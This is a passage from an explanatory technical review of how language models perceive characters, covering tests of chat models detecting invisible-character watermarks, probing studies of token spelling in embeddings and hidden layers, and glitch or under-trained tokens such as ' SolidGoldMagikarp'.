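GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro answered correctly for all ten watermarked texts and the unwatermarked original. Claude Sonnet 4 missed only Innamark. The other three models did much worse, and Teuken was right only about StegCloak and the original. All six models detected StegCloak, but only GPT-5 and Gemini detected Innamark, which Hellmeier helped develop.

A forced choice between "Yes" and "No" makes these scores hard to interpret, especially with only one unmarked text. A model that always answered "Yes" would score ten out of eleven. Teuken answered "No" to nine of the ten watermarked texts, so its correct "No" on the original is little evidence that it can detect the watermarks.

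GPT-5 and Gemini did better than they would have by always answering "Yes" or always answering "No". A model that ignored the text and answered "Yes" with probability p, independently each time, would get all eleven right with probability p¹⁰(1 − p). This is at most about 3.5%, when p is 10/11. Random guessing is therefore an unlikely explanation for a perfect score, though one more unmarked text or a second run would have made the case much stronger.

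GPT-5 and GPT-4o use the same vocabulary. If they received the same text, they also received the same tokens, so GPT-4o's failure to detect Innamark cannot be due to a discarded character. Either training had not taught it to recognize the unusual spaces, or it did not use what it had learned. A model whose tokenizer applied NFKC could fail for a different reason, because NFKC turns most of Unicode's special spaces into ordinary ones.

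#### Extracting the message

None of the models recovered the exact message when given only the method's name. "Unsure" made up 45 of the 60 replies. Gemini came closest, with "this is a secret message" for StegCloak and "secret" for UniSpaCh, but someone asked for a hidden message might guess phrases like these. Hellmeier used only one message, so there is no way to check whether Gemini's answers would have changed with a different one.

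Some replies had no visible connection to the hidden text. GPT-5 once answered "ZEZRGEPi", and Llama answered "Hello Im Your Father". In three other cases, Llama gave the name of the method or of its inventors as the watermark.

The code helped two of the models. Hellmeier had to leave Teuken out at this level because the prompts exceeded its limit of 4,096 tokens. The other five gave these replies for the ten methods:

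| Model | Exact message | Other replies |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 5 | "Secret" once, "Unsure" four times |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 4 | "secret message" once, "Secret!!" once, a garbled string once, "Unsure" three times |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0 | A version of "Hello" or "Hello World" seven times, "Secret" twice, "Unsure" once |
| GPT-4o | 0 | "HelloWorld!" once, "Unsure" nine times |
| Llama 3.3 | 0 | The method's name twice, "Hello" once, "Hello World!" once, an error message once, "Unsure" five times |

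The nine exact answers are unlikely to be lucky guesses, because the hidden message was the same as before and no model had produced it in that form without the code. GPT-5 and Gemini both recovered it from Innamark, the method that the fewest models had detected. This required distinguishing several kinds of space and converting the pattern back into letters, which is good evidence that the spaces had reached the models.

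The failures are harder to explain because a model may not have received the characters, may not have been able to tell them apart, or may have made a mistake in a long calculation. For example, every model tested at this level had detected StegCloak, but only GPT-5 could extract its message.

Claude Sonnet 4 answered "Hello" or "Hello World" seven times and was wrong each time. Hellmeier suggests that this may be related to the model's specialization in programming, since "Hello World" is the standard example text in programming lessons, but he did not test that explanation. Whether such answers count as confabulation depends on the definition.

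Hellmeier describes his results as a first snapshot. He used one passage and one message, and ran each prompt only once, although the models can give different answers to the same prompt. The newest model he tested, GPT-5, came out in August 2025, so current models may no longer fail in the same way.

### What the chat software delivers

In a chatbot, other software handles the user's text before the tokenizer does. Li and colleagues placed their 130 invisible characters between the letters "A" and "B" and asked three chatbots to repeat the text exactly. DeepSeek reproduced all 130, whether they were in the message or in an attached text file. Mistral's Le Chat reproduced all of them from the message, but for the file it returned written codes instead of the characters. ChatGPT reproduced only 32 from the message and 33 from the file.

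If the model copies a character correctly, the character almost certainly reached it. If the character is missing from the copy, ChatGPT's software may have removed it from the message or from the reply, or the model may have failed to copy it. The test cannot distinguish between these possibilities. The tokenizer is probably not the cause, because GPT-4o's tokenizer produced tokens for all 130 characters.

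If Le Chat's software converted the characters to written codes before the model ran, the model received the code numbers as ordinary visible text. It could then report an invisible character correctly just by reading the code.

Characters can also disappear before the text reaches a model. Li and colleagues put all 130 characters into a PDF and could recover at most 20, depending on the font and the program. Copying the text preserved 19 in Chrome, six in Acrobat Reader, and none in Firefox. If a researcher pasted a test sentence from Firefox and asked a model about its hidden characters, the model would be right to report none, but someone who checked only the original file would mark that answer wrong.

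## Evidence that models learn the spelling of their tokens

Even when a tokenizer preserves every character, the model has to learn which letters go with which token ID. Researchers have looked for this knowledge in the embeddings and in the layers above them. The embedding is a natural place to store a token's spelling because both are the same in every sentence. The layers above could also store spellings and add them to the hidden states when a prompt requires them. The early probes, from 2021 and 2022, tested only embeddings, in models that are small by today's standards.

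### Writing out a token from its embedding

Itzhak and Levy (2021), in *Models In a Spelling Bee*, built a probe called SpellingBee that writes out a token's characters one at a time. All it receives about the token is the embedding, e. For "cats", it computes

P(c, a, t, s | e) = P(c | e) · P(a | e, c) · P(t | e, c, a) · P(s | e, c, a, t)

so each letter depends on the embedding and on the letters before it. The embeddings stay fixed while the probe trains, which means that training cannot add any spelling to them.

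Itzhak and Levy trained the probe on 32,000 tokens from a model's vocabulary and tested it on 1,000 others. They repeated this with ten different splits and counted a spelling as correct only if every character was right.

A probe that has seen "dog" in training may find "dogs" easy, so they also ran two stricter versions. For each test token, one version removed from the training set the 20 tokens with the most similar embeddings. The other version also removed every token with the same dictionary form as a test token. The table gives the share of test tokens that the probe spelled exactly:

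| Training set | RoBERTa-Base | RoBERTa-Large | GPT-2 Medium | AraBERT-Large |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No tokens removed | 27.3% | 31.8% | 32.9% | 40.9% |
| Similar tokens removed | 15.7% | 18.2% | 17.9% | 21.9% |
| Similar and related tokens removed | 15.7% | 17.7% | 16.5% | 19.5% |
| Random vectors instead of embeddings | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

RoBERTa and GPT-2 are English models from 2019, and AraBERT is an Arabic model from 2020. Removing the related words cuts the scores by 40% to 50%, so those words accounted for much of the unfiltered result. The rest is harder to dismiss, because with random vectors the probe could still tell tokens apart and learn which letter sequences are common in English, but it spelled none of the test tokens correctly.

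The probe's mistakes were also closer to the target when it was given the real embeddings. It wrote "Redd" for "Reed", "breach" for "break" and "Cople" for "Copy". Given random vectors, it wrote word-like strings unrelated to the target, such as "fomparing" for "Reed".

The probe spelled short tokens much better than long ones. Without any filter, it spelled most tokens of two to four characters correctly, but with similar tokens removed, it got hardly any of six or more characters exactly right. It also did better on common tokens, but these tend to be short, and Itzhak and Levy could not tell whether frequency or length was responsible.

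A low score in this test does not always mean that the spelling is missing, because the score also depends on how the embedding stores the letters. CharacterBERT builds its word embeddings from characters. Yet in a separate test on whole words, with similar words removed from the probe's training data, SpellingBee spelled only 12.9% of CharacterBERT's words exactly, not far above the 9.6% for RoBERTa-Base. When Itzhak and Levy trained a set of embeddings specifically to store spellings for SpellingBee, a new copy of the probe spelled 93.5% of the held-out tokens.

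### Testing for one letter at a time

In *What do tokens know about their characters and how do they know it?*, Kaushal and Mahowald (2022) asked the easier question of whether a token contains a given letter at all. They trained a separate classifier for each of the 26 letters, and half of each classifier's examples contained its letter. They put all forms of a word in either the training data or the test data.

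They report F1, a score out of 100 that combines how many of the tokens the probe marks really contain the letter and how many of the tokens with the letter it finds. Guessing gives about 50. Their averages include these:

| What the probe received | Average F1 |
|---|---|
| GPT-J embeddings | 93.7 |
| RoBERTa embeddings | 86.4 |
| GPT-2 embeddings | 84.3 |
| BERT embeddings (uncased) | 77.5 |
| GloVe vectors | 67.6 |
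| Grammatical labels only, from a tagger built on GPT-J | 61.2 |
| Grammatical labels only, from the program spaCy | 52.3 |
| Random vectors (the control for GPT-J) | 48.4 |

GPT-J is an open model with six billion parameters. GloVe is an older method that gives each whole word one fixed vector, based on the words that occur near it.

The figure for GPT-J is probably too high. Kaushal and Mahowald also describe its scores for individual letters, which were over 93 for the rare letters j, w, x, q and z and between 83 and 86 for the four worst, u, a, o and e. Suppose the other 17 letters scored no more than 93. Even with perfect scores on the five rare letters, the average would then be at most

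(5 × 100 + 17 × 93 + 4 × 86) / 26 ≈ 93.3

Sato and Sasano (2026) say in *How Do Language Models Acquire Character-Level Information?* that the published averages for GPT-J, GPT-2 and uncased BERT are actually the scores for the letter z alone. When they ran the test on all the letters, accuracy was 88.0% for GPT-J, 79.4% for GPT-2 and 69.1% for BERT.

They also noticed that long tokens are more likely than short ones to contain any given letter, so a probe can do fairly well just by detecting length. When they matched the mix of lengths in tokens with and without the letter, the scores fell to 84.0% for GPT-J, 75.5% for GPT-2 and 67.1% for BERT, still well above the 50% expected from guessing. If the GloVe score is also for z alone, it cannot be compared with the scores for grammatical labels, which cover all 26 letters.

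Kaushal and Mahowald found similar results outside English. For a multilingual model, average F1 was 81.0 on Latin letters, 78.6 on Devanagari, 76.4 on Arabic and 81.4 on Cyrillic. However, they did not keep related words together in this test.

They also tested whether a probe could tell from two GPT-J embeddings that one token occurs inside another, as "ome" does in "some". The probe reached an F1 of 86.6, compared with 70.0 for random vectors. The random baseline is high because some strings, like "en", occur inside so many tokens that a probe can learn to predict a match for them. An F1 of 86.6 is therefore weaker evidence here than it would be in the single-letter test.

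### How a model can learn spelling from ordinary text

A word's spelling has little to do with its meaning, and a model does not obviously need to know it to predict text. Kaushal and Mahowald proposed two ways a model could learn spelling anyway.

A token's part of speech is one clue to its letters. About 12% of English words contain a y, but 85% of adverbs do. A model has to learn which tokens are adverbs to predict text well, and an embedding that records this also gives evidence about whether the token contains a y. The probe for y was most confident about the tokens "lly", "selectively", "subtly" and "mechanically".

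The probes that received only grammatical labels show how well grammar alone can predict a token's letters. They did best on letters that often appear in endings, such as s and y, and poorly on b, m and q. Their averages of 52.3 and 61.2 are far below GPT-J's score, even on Sato and Sasano's figures, so grammar can account for only part of the spelling information in the embeddings. The higher average may also overstate grammar's contribution, since a tagger that works from GPT-J's embeddings could pass on other information from them.

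The other account starts from the fact that a tokenizer splits related strings in different ways. GPT-J's tokenizer treats "dictionary" like this:

| Text | Tokens |
|---|---|
| dictionary, after a space | dictionary |
| dictionary, with no space | d, ictionary |
| dictionaries, after a space | diction, aries |
| dictionaries, with no space | d, iction, aries |
| dicionary (a misspelling) | d, icion, ary |

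A word's variants and misspellings turn up in similar sentences, so a model will predict text better if it treats them as related. It could learn each connection separately, but learning the letters would cover every case, including misspellings it has never seen. Kaushal and Mahowald estimated that in a sixth of the Pile, GPT-J's training data, a long word has more than 200 different tokenizations on average, most of them probably due to misspellings and variants.

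If they are right, more varied tokenization should improve knowledge of letters. They tested this by training a simple type of word embedding several times on the same text, each time splitting a different share of the words at random. "Schematics", normally split into "sche", "mat" and "ics", might become "schema" and "tics".

| Share of words split at random | Average F1 |
|---|---|
| 0% | 63.2 |
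| 5% | 66.0 |
| 10% | 65.6 |
| 20% | 64.2 |
| 50% | 62.3 |

A little variation raised the score by almost three points. Too much variation removed the gain, probably because each token then occurred less often in a fairly small text. The effect was consistent but small, and Kaushal and Mahowald present it only as a proof of concept, leaving large models for later work.

#### Training on altered text

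Sato and Sasano trained small language models from scratch on text they had altered, to see which regularities the models needed. After ordinary training, their main model scored 66.7% on the single-letter test, where the tokens were of equal length and chance was 50%.

In one version of the text, every letter was replaced at random, so "she" became "xwe" in one place and something else in the next. Accuracy fell to 50.0%, as expected, when the model's tokens were whole words, but was 58.2% with byte-pair encoding. Random letters have no grammar or meaning, so the extra information must have come from the tokenizer.

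The order in which a tokenizer merges characters gives a model some information about spelling. For example, if the tokenizer merges b and c before c and d, the string "abcd" with a space in front becomes "␣a" and "bcd". If c and d have priority, it becomes "␣ab" and "cd". Pairs of letters that merge late are therefore more likely to have a token boundary between them than pairs that merge early. A model that learns which tokens tend to follow one another indirectly learns something about the letters at their edges.

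To check this, Sato and Sasano built a tokenizer from all strings of one to three letters and ran it on the random text. The probe reached 62.4% accuracy. They then replaced each token with a random one of the same length, which removed the pattern at the boundaries, and the probe's accuracy fell to 50.1%.

English spelling rules also help models learn spelling. "Tch", for example, usually follows a short vowel, as in "catch" and "kitchen", so the letters of one token limit what the next can contain. Sato and Sasano cut ordinary English into three-letter pieces, so that "enterprise" became "ent", "erp", "ris" and "e", which removes the effect of merges. Probe accuracy was 80.3% for pieces inside a word and 50.1% for pieces at the start. They argue that the first piece has nothing before it to restrict its letters. This does not explain why the pieces after it provided no information about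 its letters either.

Even a model that receives whole words as tokens learned something about their spelling, with a probe accuracy of 61.2% after training on normal text. Part of this comes from word endings, since reducing words to their stems before training lowered accuracy to 57.3%. Part may come from groups of words that share letters and meaning, such as "slip", "slide" and "slope". When the probe's training and test words had different letters next to the target letter, so it could not rely on familiar pairs like "sl", accuracy fell to between 57% and 58%.

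These experiments explain how a small model can get from 50% to 67% at detecting letters, but not how a large one can spell a word perfectly. Sato and Sasano say it is unclear which cues matter in larger models, and they did not remove word lists or spelling rules from their training text. Large models may learn much of their spelling from such explicit sources. Kaushal and Mahowald found only weak signs of this in GPT-J. If alphabetical word lists were the main source, their probe should be much better on first letters than on others, but it detected 95.2% of first letters and 94.5% of second letters.

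Itzhak and Levy also tested whether a model benefits from knowing the spellings in advance. They trained RoBERTa-Large from scratch twice, once from random embeddings and once from embeddings they had trained to encode spelling. After the first 1,000 of roughly 16,000 training steps, the two models' prediction errors on held-out text never differed by more than 0.01. Rabe and colleagues, however, report consistent improvements across model sizes and standard benchmarks when they add spelling to the embeddings. Their method builds the characters into the model permanently, whereas Itzhak and Levy supplied them only at the start and let training change the embeddings. This may explain the different results, but the two studies also used different models and tests.

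### Spelling out a word, layer by layer

In *Spelling-out is not Straightforward*, Hiraoka and Inui (2025) studied four newer models with seven to eight billion parameters and looked for spelling information in the layers after the embeddings as well. From each model's vocabulary, they took the tokens that consist of a space followed by at least five lowercase letters. Each test item was a single token, so the tokenizer's splits could not reveal any of its letters.

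The first experiment tested whether the models could spell. Each prompt contained three examples, such as "hello : h e l l o", followed by a new token and a colon. LLaMA3-8B spelled 94.4% of its 19,724 tokens perfectly, but Amber-6.7B spelled only 58.9% of its 6,130. All four models got the first letter right over 94% of the time and the fifth letter right over 70% of the time.

This is more direct evidence than any probe can give. LLaMA3 received one ID number and produced the right letters in the right order, so it must have learned them in training. It may have seen some common words spelled out, but the test also included fragments like "somew" and "immedi", which people have little reason to spell. Hiraoka and Inui do not give a separate score for the fragments.

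#### Probing the embeddings and the layers

Next they trained probes to predict the letter at a given position, choosing from all 26. Given only the token's embedding, the probes for LLaMA3, Gemma and Qwen2.5 predicted the first letter correctly over 80% of the time, but their accuracy fell steadily from the second letter to the fifth.

The probe did much worse on Amber than on the other three models, even for the first letter. But Amber itself gave the correct first letter more than 94% of the time, so it had clearly learned letters that the probe could not detect in its embeddings. A model may still have learned a token's spelling when a probe fails on the embedding.

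The layers above the embedding may supply the letters instead. To see at which layer this happens, Hiraoka and Inui applied their probes to the hidden states after each layer, at the position just before the letter being probed. For the third letter of "token", for example, the prompt ended with "token : t o" and the probe received the hidden state at the "o".

The probes were right part of the time in the early layers and mostly got worse in the middle layers. Accuracy then rose sharply at what Hiraoka and Inui call the "breakthrough" layer, and by the last layers it almost matched the accuracy of the model's own spelling. The rise came about 45% of the way through the layers in LLaMA3 and later in Gemma, and it was more gradual in Amber. The pattern was similar when slashes instead of spaces separated the letters.

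#### Why the letters already written matter

These hidden states contain information about the preceding letters as well as the model's knowledge of the word. At the "o" in "token : t o", the model has processed the word and the letters t and o, so each layer can use all of them, and so can the probe. Some letters are easy to predict from those before them, without any knowledge of the word. After "s t r a w b e r r", the next letter is very likely to be y.

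Hiraoka and Inui could have measured this by giving a probe only the earlier letters, but they report no such test. The first-letter results do not have this problem, because the model has not written anything at that point.

The scores at the final layers also need caution, because the model computes its next token from the final hidden state. If it is about to write "k", that state has to favour "k", so a probe that reads "k" from it is mostly detecting the model's upcoming output. The sharp rise in scores at lower layers is more informative, since it shows roughly where in the computation the next letter becomes available.

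#### Neurons and attention

Hiraoka and Inui looked for individual neurons that contribute to the right letter. A neuron here is a single value computed inside a layer. For a neuron w with normal value w̄, a correct next letter c and a prompt x, they calculated

Attr(w | c, x) = (w̄ / m) × Σ ∂P(kw̄/m) / ∂w, summed over k = 1, …, m

P(v) is the probability the model gives the letter c when the neuron is set to v. The calculation raises the neuron from near zero to its normal value, w̄, in 20 steps (m = 20) and adds up how strongly the probability responds at each step. The result approximates P(w̄) − P(0), the probability the neuron contributes.

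They kept neurons that ranked in the top 1% for at least 750 of 1,000 sampled tokens. Most were in two groups, one in the middle layers, which loosely matches the breakthrough, and one near the end. Switching off the 100 most influential neurons in LLaMA3 reduced accuracy a little for the first two letters and considerably more for later ones.

The experiment shows that spelling depends on these neurons, but they probably do not store spellings, because a neuron that matters for three quarters of all words cannot hold the letters of any one of them. It more likely supports the general procedure of going through a word and writing its letters. This fits Hiraoka and Inui's conclusion that spelling out is a task the model learns. They expect that success at it will not carry over to less familiar tasks, such as spelling backwards.

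Attention weights, which measure how strongly a layer draws on each earlier position, provide further evidence. In three of the four models, attention to the target word peaked at the breakthrough layer, perhaps because the model retrieves the next letter from the word there. The fourth model, Amber, did not show this match, and a match alone does not prove that the attention caused the jump.

### Do embeddings contain the spelling?

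A heading in Hiraoka and Inui's paper reads "Embeddings do not Know Characters", while Itzhak and Levy write that models learn the spelling of their tokens "to a surprising extent". The results conflict much less than these quotations suggest, because the probes had to predict different things.

The test for whether a token contains an "a" has two possible answers and doesn't measure letter order. "Stop", "spot" and "pots" have the same answers for all 26 letters, so a probe could get every answer right for a word and still be unable to identify its third letter. This also explains why Kaushal and Mahowald found almost no decline between the first letter and the second. Their probe only had to detect that a letter was somewhere in the token, whereas Hiraoka and Inui's had to identify the letter at each position.

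Exact spelling is harder still because one wrong letter makes the whole word wrong. A probe that gets each letter right 85% of the time, independently of the others, would spell a seven-letter token perfectly about 32% of the time (0.85⁷). This is close to the unfiltered score for RoBERTa-Large, so a probe can score 32% even when the embeddings contain quite a lot of information about each letter.

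| | Itzhak and Levy | Kaushal and Mahowald | Hiraoka and Inui |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the probe predicts | The whole spelling | Whether a letter is present | The letter at one position |
| Score from guessing | About 0% | About 50 (F1) | Low: 26 choices |
| Letters the probe can use | Those it has already written | None | None with embeddings; those already written with hidden states |
| Related words kept apart | Yes, in the stricter versions | Yes, for English | No |
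| Token length | All lengths | All lengths | Five letters or more |

Some of these differences raise one study's scores and some raise another's. SpellingBee can use the letters it has already written to predict the next one, while Hiraoka and Inui's embedding probes predicted the third letter without the first two. Hiraoka and Inui also left out short tokens, which are the easiest. In Sato and Sasano's small model, single-letter accuracy was 80.4% for tokens of up to three letters and 62.3% for those of seven or more. But Hiraoka and Inui split their tokens at random, so their probes may have benefited from training on words related to the test words. Without that overlap, their embedding scores might have been even lower.

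The models differed too. The early ones had roughly 110 million to six billion parameters and the later ones about seven billion or more, with vocabularies from 32,000 to 256,000 tokens. Nobody has run all three tests on the same model with the same tokens.

Together, the studies suggest that a token's embedding usually encodes which letters the token contains and often which one comes first, but encodes the order of the rest less reliably. In models that spell well, the layers supply much of the missing information.

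### What a probe can and cannot show

Some of a probe's success may come from its own training, and control tasks measure how much. A probe given random vectors instead of embeddings can still learn which letters are common and how English words usually look. If a probe scores higher with the real embeddings, the difference has to come from them. Another control keeps the real embeddings and shuffles the answers, as *SubTokenTest* (Hou, Hu and Zhang, 2026) did when probing for letter counts.

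Neither control rules out that the vectors encode something merely correlated with the letters. If an embedding encodes only that "quickly" is an adverb, a probe can correctly predict a y, but it has no basis for predicting the q and would wrongly predict a y in the adverb "fast". Equal token lengths and probes on grammatical labels help exclude particular explanations of this kind, but researchers can only test for the ones they think of.

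GloVe, whose vectors reflect how people use whole words without splitting them into tokens, provides a broader check. With similar words removed, SpellingBee correctly spelled only 1.6% of GloVe's words, compared with 9.6% for RoBERTa-Base. The way people use a word apparently suggests some of its letters but very rarely all of them.

A poor score is even harder to interpret, because it shows only that a particular probe, with a particular amount of training, did not find spelling information. Hiraoka and Inui could not extract letters from embeddings with a linear classifier, which only computes weighted sums of the numbers in a vector, but they could with a small neural network. Itzhak and Levy's probe improved with more training examples.

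Even a very good score does not show that the model uses what the probe found. Yang, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested whether models use such information in *Word Recovery in Large Language Models Enables Character-Level Tokenization Robustness*, but in the opposite direction, from letters to words. They gave models questions split into single characters and decoded many of the original word tokens from the hidden states. They then subtracted the part of each hidden state that pointed towards the decoded word and measured how well the models still answered.

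In Llama-3.2-3B, only about a quarter of the words were decodable in the early layers, but removing them from that point on made the answers much worse. Most of the words became decodable in later layers, but removing them only there hardly changed the answers.

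## Tokens whose spelling was never learned

A vocabulary can contain tokens that the model almost never received in training, so it had little chance to learn their spelling. These tokens are often called glitch tokens, because they can cause strange replies, or under-trained tokens, after the suspected cause of those replies.

### How a vocabulary gets unused tokens

Developers sometimes train the tokenizer and the model on different collections of text. A string that is common enough in the tokenizer's training text gets its own token, even if it hardly occurs in the model's.

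The best-known example is " SolidGoldMagikarp" (with a leading space), the username of a frequent poster on a Reddit forum where people count upwards, one number per comment. The name became token 43453 in the vocabulary that GPT-2 and GPT-3 share. Rumbelow and Watkins (2023), in *SolidGoldMagikarp (plus, prompt generation)*, suggest that OpenAI chose the models' training text more carefully than the text used to build the vocabulary, and may have left out sources like Reddit threads, game logs and the internal pages of online shops.

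Merging also leaves behind tokens that are rarely used. Tang, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *GlitchPatch*, give the example of "rastructure", which the tokenizer of Qwen3.8-27B creates as a step toward building "Infrastructure". Since the tokenizer normally goes on to build the longer token, the model rarely receives "rastructure" by itself.

In an ordinary training step, the model's prediction error changes only the embeddings of tokens in the current text. If a token never appears, the only thing that can change its embedding e is weight decay, a common setting that shrinks all the numbers slightly at every step. After n steps with learning rate η and decay strength λ, the embedding is

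eₙ = (1 − ηλ)ⁿ e₀

where e₀ is the random starting vector. Without decay (λ = 0), it stays where it started. With η = 0.0003 and λ = 0.1, 100,000 steps shrink it to about 5% of its original length. In neither case does it gain any information about the token's letters.

This applies to models that keep separate tables for input and output tokens. Some models, including GPT-2, use one table for both. In those models, the embedding of an unused token does change, because the model learns at every step not to predict that token, but this doesn't teach the model the token's spelling either.

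### From " SolidGoldMagikarp" to "distribute"

Rumbelow and Watkins came across these tokens while grouping GPT embeddings into clusters. Strange strings kept turning up near the centres of the clusters, and in some models they were also unusually close to the average of all the embeddings. In GPT-J, the average token is 1.003 away from that point, but " SolidGoldMagikarp" is only 0.063 away.

The same list of GPT-J tokens supports the idea that lack of training is the reason. GPT-J's vocabulary has a token for each of the 256 possible bytes, but 13 of those bytes never occur in valid UTF-8 text. All 13 are among the 50 tokens closest to the average, at almost the same distance as " SolidGoldMagikarp".

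When Rumbelow and Watkins asked ChatGPT to repeat " SolidGoldMagikarp", this is what happened:

| Stage | Result |
|---|---|
| String | " SolidGoldMagikarp", a space and 17 letters |
| Token ID | 43453 |
| What the ID determines | All 18 characters, in order |
| What training had taught the model about them | Probably nothing |
| Reply | "distribute" |

ChatGPT gave this reply reliably over many attempts. It repeated " TheNitromeFan" as "182" and " guiActiveUn" as " reception".

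They then tested all 50,257 tokens on a version of GPT-3 trained to follow instructions, and tried the few thousand it had trouble with on ChatGPT. This left 374 tokens, of which they classed 133 as "truly weird" and 241 as "merely confused". The second group is mostly word fragments. ChatGPT repeated "bsite" as "website" and "ysics" as "physics", so it had evidently learned something about these tokens, and it could produce them as part of a longer word.

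With the weirder tokens, GPT-3 sometimes answered letter by letter, with hyphens or quotation marks between the letters, although the prompt had only asked it to repeat the string. Joined together, the letters give these words:

| String to repeat | What GPT-3 spelled out |
|---|---|
| " strutConnector" | CATERPOOL, CATONEY, CATS, CATERROW |
| " RandomRedditorWithNo" | SANMAKERE, Sanema, SANKANDARA |
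| "SpaceEngineers" | SINGURID, singuard |
| "oreAndOnline" | NESTARD |

These look like ordinary attempts to spell a word, and the format gives no hint that the letters are wrong.

### Are the wrong answers arbitrary?

The letters in the replies have little to do with the string, but they aren't random. All four replies for " strutConnector" start with "cat", and all three for " RandomRedditorWithNo" start with "san". Rumbelow and Watkins picked these examples from a very large number of replies, so the examples may exaggerate the pattern. Still, an untrained embedding is a fixed vector, so it can push the model towards the same wrong answer each time.

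Other replies were less stable. Even when it was set to always choose the most likely next token, GPT-3 answered " guiActiveUn" about equally often with "You are not a robot" and "You are a banana". Rumbelow and Watkins guess that several continuations had nearly the same probability, so tiny rounding errors determined which one was chosen. ChatGPT's answer for " Smartstocks" changed from "Followers" to "406" within a couple of weeks, though OpenAI was changing ChatGPT at the time.

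The answers may be stable because the model treats an unfamiliar token as a known one with a similar embedding. A commenter on Rumbelow and Watkins's follow-up, *SolidGoldMagikarp II* (2023), asked another GPT-3 model for words associated with " SolidGoldMagikarp". The reply began "Disperse, Allocate, Circulate, Divide", all close in meaning to "distribute". Two related models therefore seem to have treated the token similarly on different tasks.

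Nobody outside OpenAI could check whether the two embeddings were close, because the company had not published GPT-3's embeddings. Rumbelow and Watkins looked for neighbours in GPT-2 and GPT-J, but the glitch tokens were near almost every token they checked, so closeness did not explain any particular answer. They estimate that about 15% of GPT-3's replies contained " newcom", a fragment of "newcomer", whatever token they had asked about. GPT-2 and GPT-J did not produce the fragment in this way.

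Some tokens had clearly received a little training. GPT-3 associated " gmaxwell", the username of a Bitcoin developer, with "Cryptocurrency, Blockchain, Bitcoin", even though it is on the list of tokens that models failed to repeat. A model can evidently learn what a token is about before it learns to reproduce it.

#### Do models say they cannot read the token?

When asked to repeat one of these tokens, GPT-3 sometimes gave replies such as "I can't hear you" or "I don't know what you're trying to say". These replies may reflect something real about the input, since the models repeated most other tokens without trouble. But GPT-3 also answered such requests with insults, unrelated words and the claim that the user was "not authorized to access this information". In the published replies, it never identified the actual problem, which was that it had received a token but did not know its letters.

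Rumbelow and Watkins don't report how often each type of reply occurred. Later tests usually don't show this either, because they only measure whether the answer is correct. An honest "I can't read that string" would count as a failure, just like an invented spelling.

### Finding under-trained tokens

Land and Bartolo (2024), in *Fishing for Magikarp*, developed a way to find these tokens without sending every one to the model. They first rank the vocabulary by signs of missing training in the model's stored numbers. If the model has separate input and output tables, one such sign is a short input embedding, as measured by

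‖e‖ = √(e₁² + e₂² + … + e_d²)

where d is the number of values in the vector. This works because unused embeddings either start small and stay small or shrink towards zero.

For models with a shared table, Land and Bartolo use the vectors that produce the output probabilities. Training pushes the vectors of all unused tokens in a similar direction, since the model should never predict any of them. Land and Bartolo average the vectors of tokens that are certain to be unused, such as spare entries that developers add to round up the vocabulary size, and then look for other tokens whose vectors point in almost the same direction as that average.

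Next, they ask the model to repeat the most suspicious tokens, about 2% of the vocabulary. They count a token as under-trained if the model gives it a probability below 1% in every prompt. Typically, between 0.1% and 1% of a model's vocabulary is under-trained by this measure, or 100 to 1,000 tokens in a vocabulary of 100,000.

*Addressing Tokenization Inconsistency in Steganography and Watermarking Based on Large Language Models* (2025) describes three other methods that look for different signs. GlitchHunter searches for clusters of similar embeddings, GlitchProber looks for unusual attention patterns and values in the middle layers, and GlitchMiner looks for tokens that make the model's next prediction especially uncertain.

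Asking a model to repeat a token is an imperfect test of whether it knows the token's spelling. The model can copy the token by predicting the same ID again, without knowing any of its letters. It can also know the spelling but fail because it has learned never to output that token. Asking for separate letters avoids both problems, because the model has to know the letters but can write them with common tokens.

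### Glitch tokens in current models

Tang and colleagues tested every token in the vocabularies of ten models, including recent ones from the Qwen, Gemma and GLM families. They asked each model to repeat the token, spell it and count its characters, and called it a glitch token if the model failed any of these tasks. By this definition, glitch tokens made up 11.9% to 19.5% of each vocabulary.

They also report how many tokens fail if the length test, or both the length and spelling tests, are left out. From these figures one can work out at which task each token first failed:

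| Model | Failed to repeat | Repeated but misspelled | Only the length was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-27B | 16,884 (6.8%) | 6,822 (2.7%) | 5,745 (2.3%) |
| Gemma-4-31B | 21,740 (8.3%) | 7,820 (3.0%) | 6,485 (2.5%) |
| GLM-4.7-Flash | 12,204 (7.9%) | 4,822 (3.1%) | 3,418 (2.2%) |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 10,049 (7.8%) | 3,439 (2.7%) | 2,390 (1.9%) |

The middle column confirms that models can copy thousands of tokens that they fail to spell.

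Most of these failures probably don't come from missing training. Even the repetition failure rates are far above Land and Bartolo's 0.1% to 1%. One reason is that Tang and colleagues required the reply to match the token exactly, so a model that completes "bsite" to "website" fails, even if it gave "bsite" a fairly high probability. They also included tokens that contain only part of a character's bytes, which are hard to repeat or spell regardless of training.

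Model size also matters. Llama-3.1-8B and Llama-3.1-70B have the same vocabulary, but the 8B model failed at least one task on 22,026 tokens and the 70B model on 15,878. This difference suggests that tokens missing from the training text don't account for every failure, since the two models were trained on similar text.

The evidence for the newest closed models is weaker. Tang and colleagues say the problem persists in GPT-5, GPT-6 and Claude Opus 5, but they cite online posts rather than their own tests. The source for GPT-6 is a bug report about ChatGPT repeating a token endlessly, and that repetition could have other causes.

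### Rare words made of familiar tokens

A string can be very rare without containing any rare tokens. The tokenizer usually splits a new surname or a random password into short pieces that appeared many times in training, and the model can use what it learned about each piece.

Rumbelow and Watkins tested this in their follow-up. They gave three models examples of strings being repeated, followed by a new string:

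| Model | 85 glitch tokens | 100 English words | 100 nonsense strings |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 21% | 82% | 89% |
| GPT-2 XL | 51% | 98% | 94% |
| GPT-J | 20% | 100% | 100% |

GPT-J repeated all the nonsense strings correctly, although it had probably never seen most of them. So unfamiliar strings are not the problem. But the test measured only copying, so it doesn't prove that GPT-J could have spelled the strings.

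Tang and colleagues made a more direct comparison by replacing each glitch token with other tokens that decode to exactly the same text, using only tokens that had passed all three tests. On average, this fixed 85% of the glitch tokens, meaning that the model could now repeat them, spell them and count their characters. The model had not changed, so it already had the knowledge to answer correctly, but could not use it when it received the string as a single ID.

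The 85% figure depends on choosing a good split for each token. Tang and colleagues tried up to eight splits per token, kept the best, and measured success with new prompts. Undoing only the last merge fixed between 38% and 44% of the glitch tokens in three models, and splitting them into single characters or bytes fixed between 48% and 54%. A model that still fails when the characters are in separate tokens must have some other difficulty, perhaps with counting or with text divided in such an unusual way.

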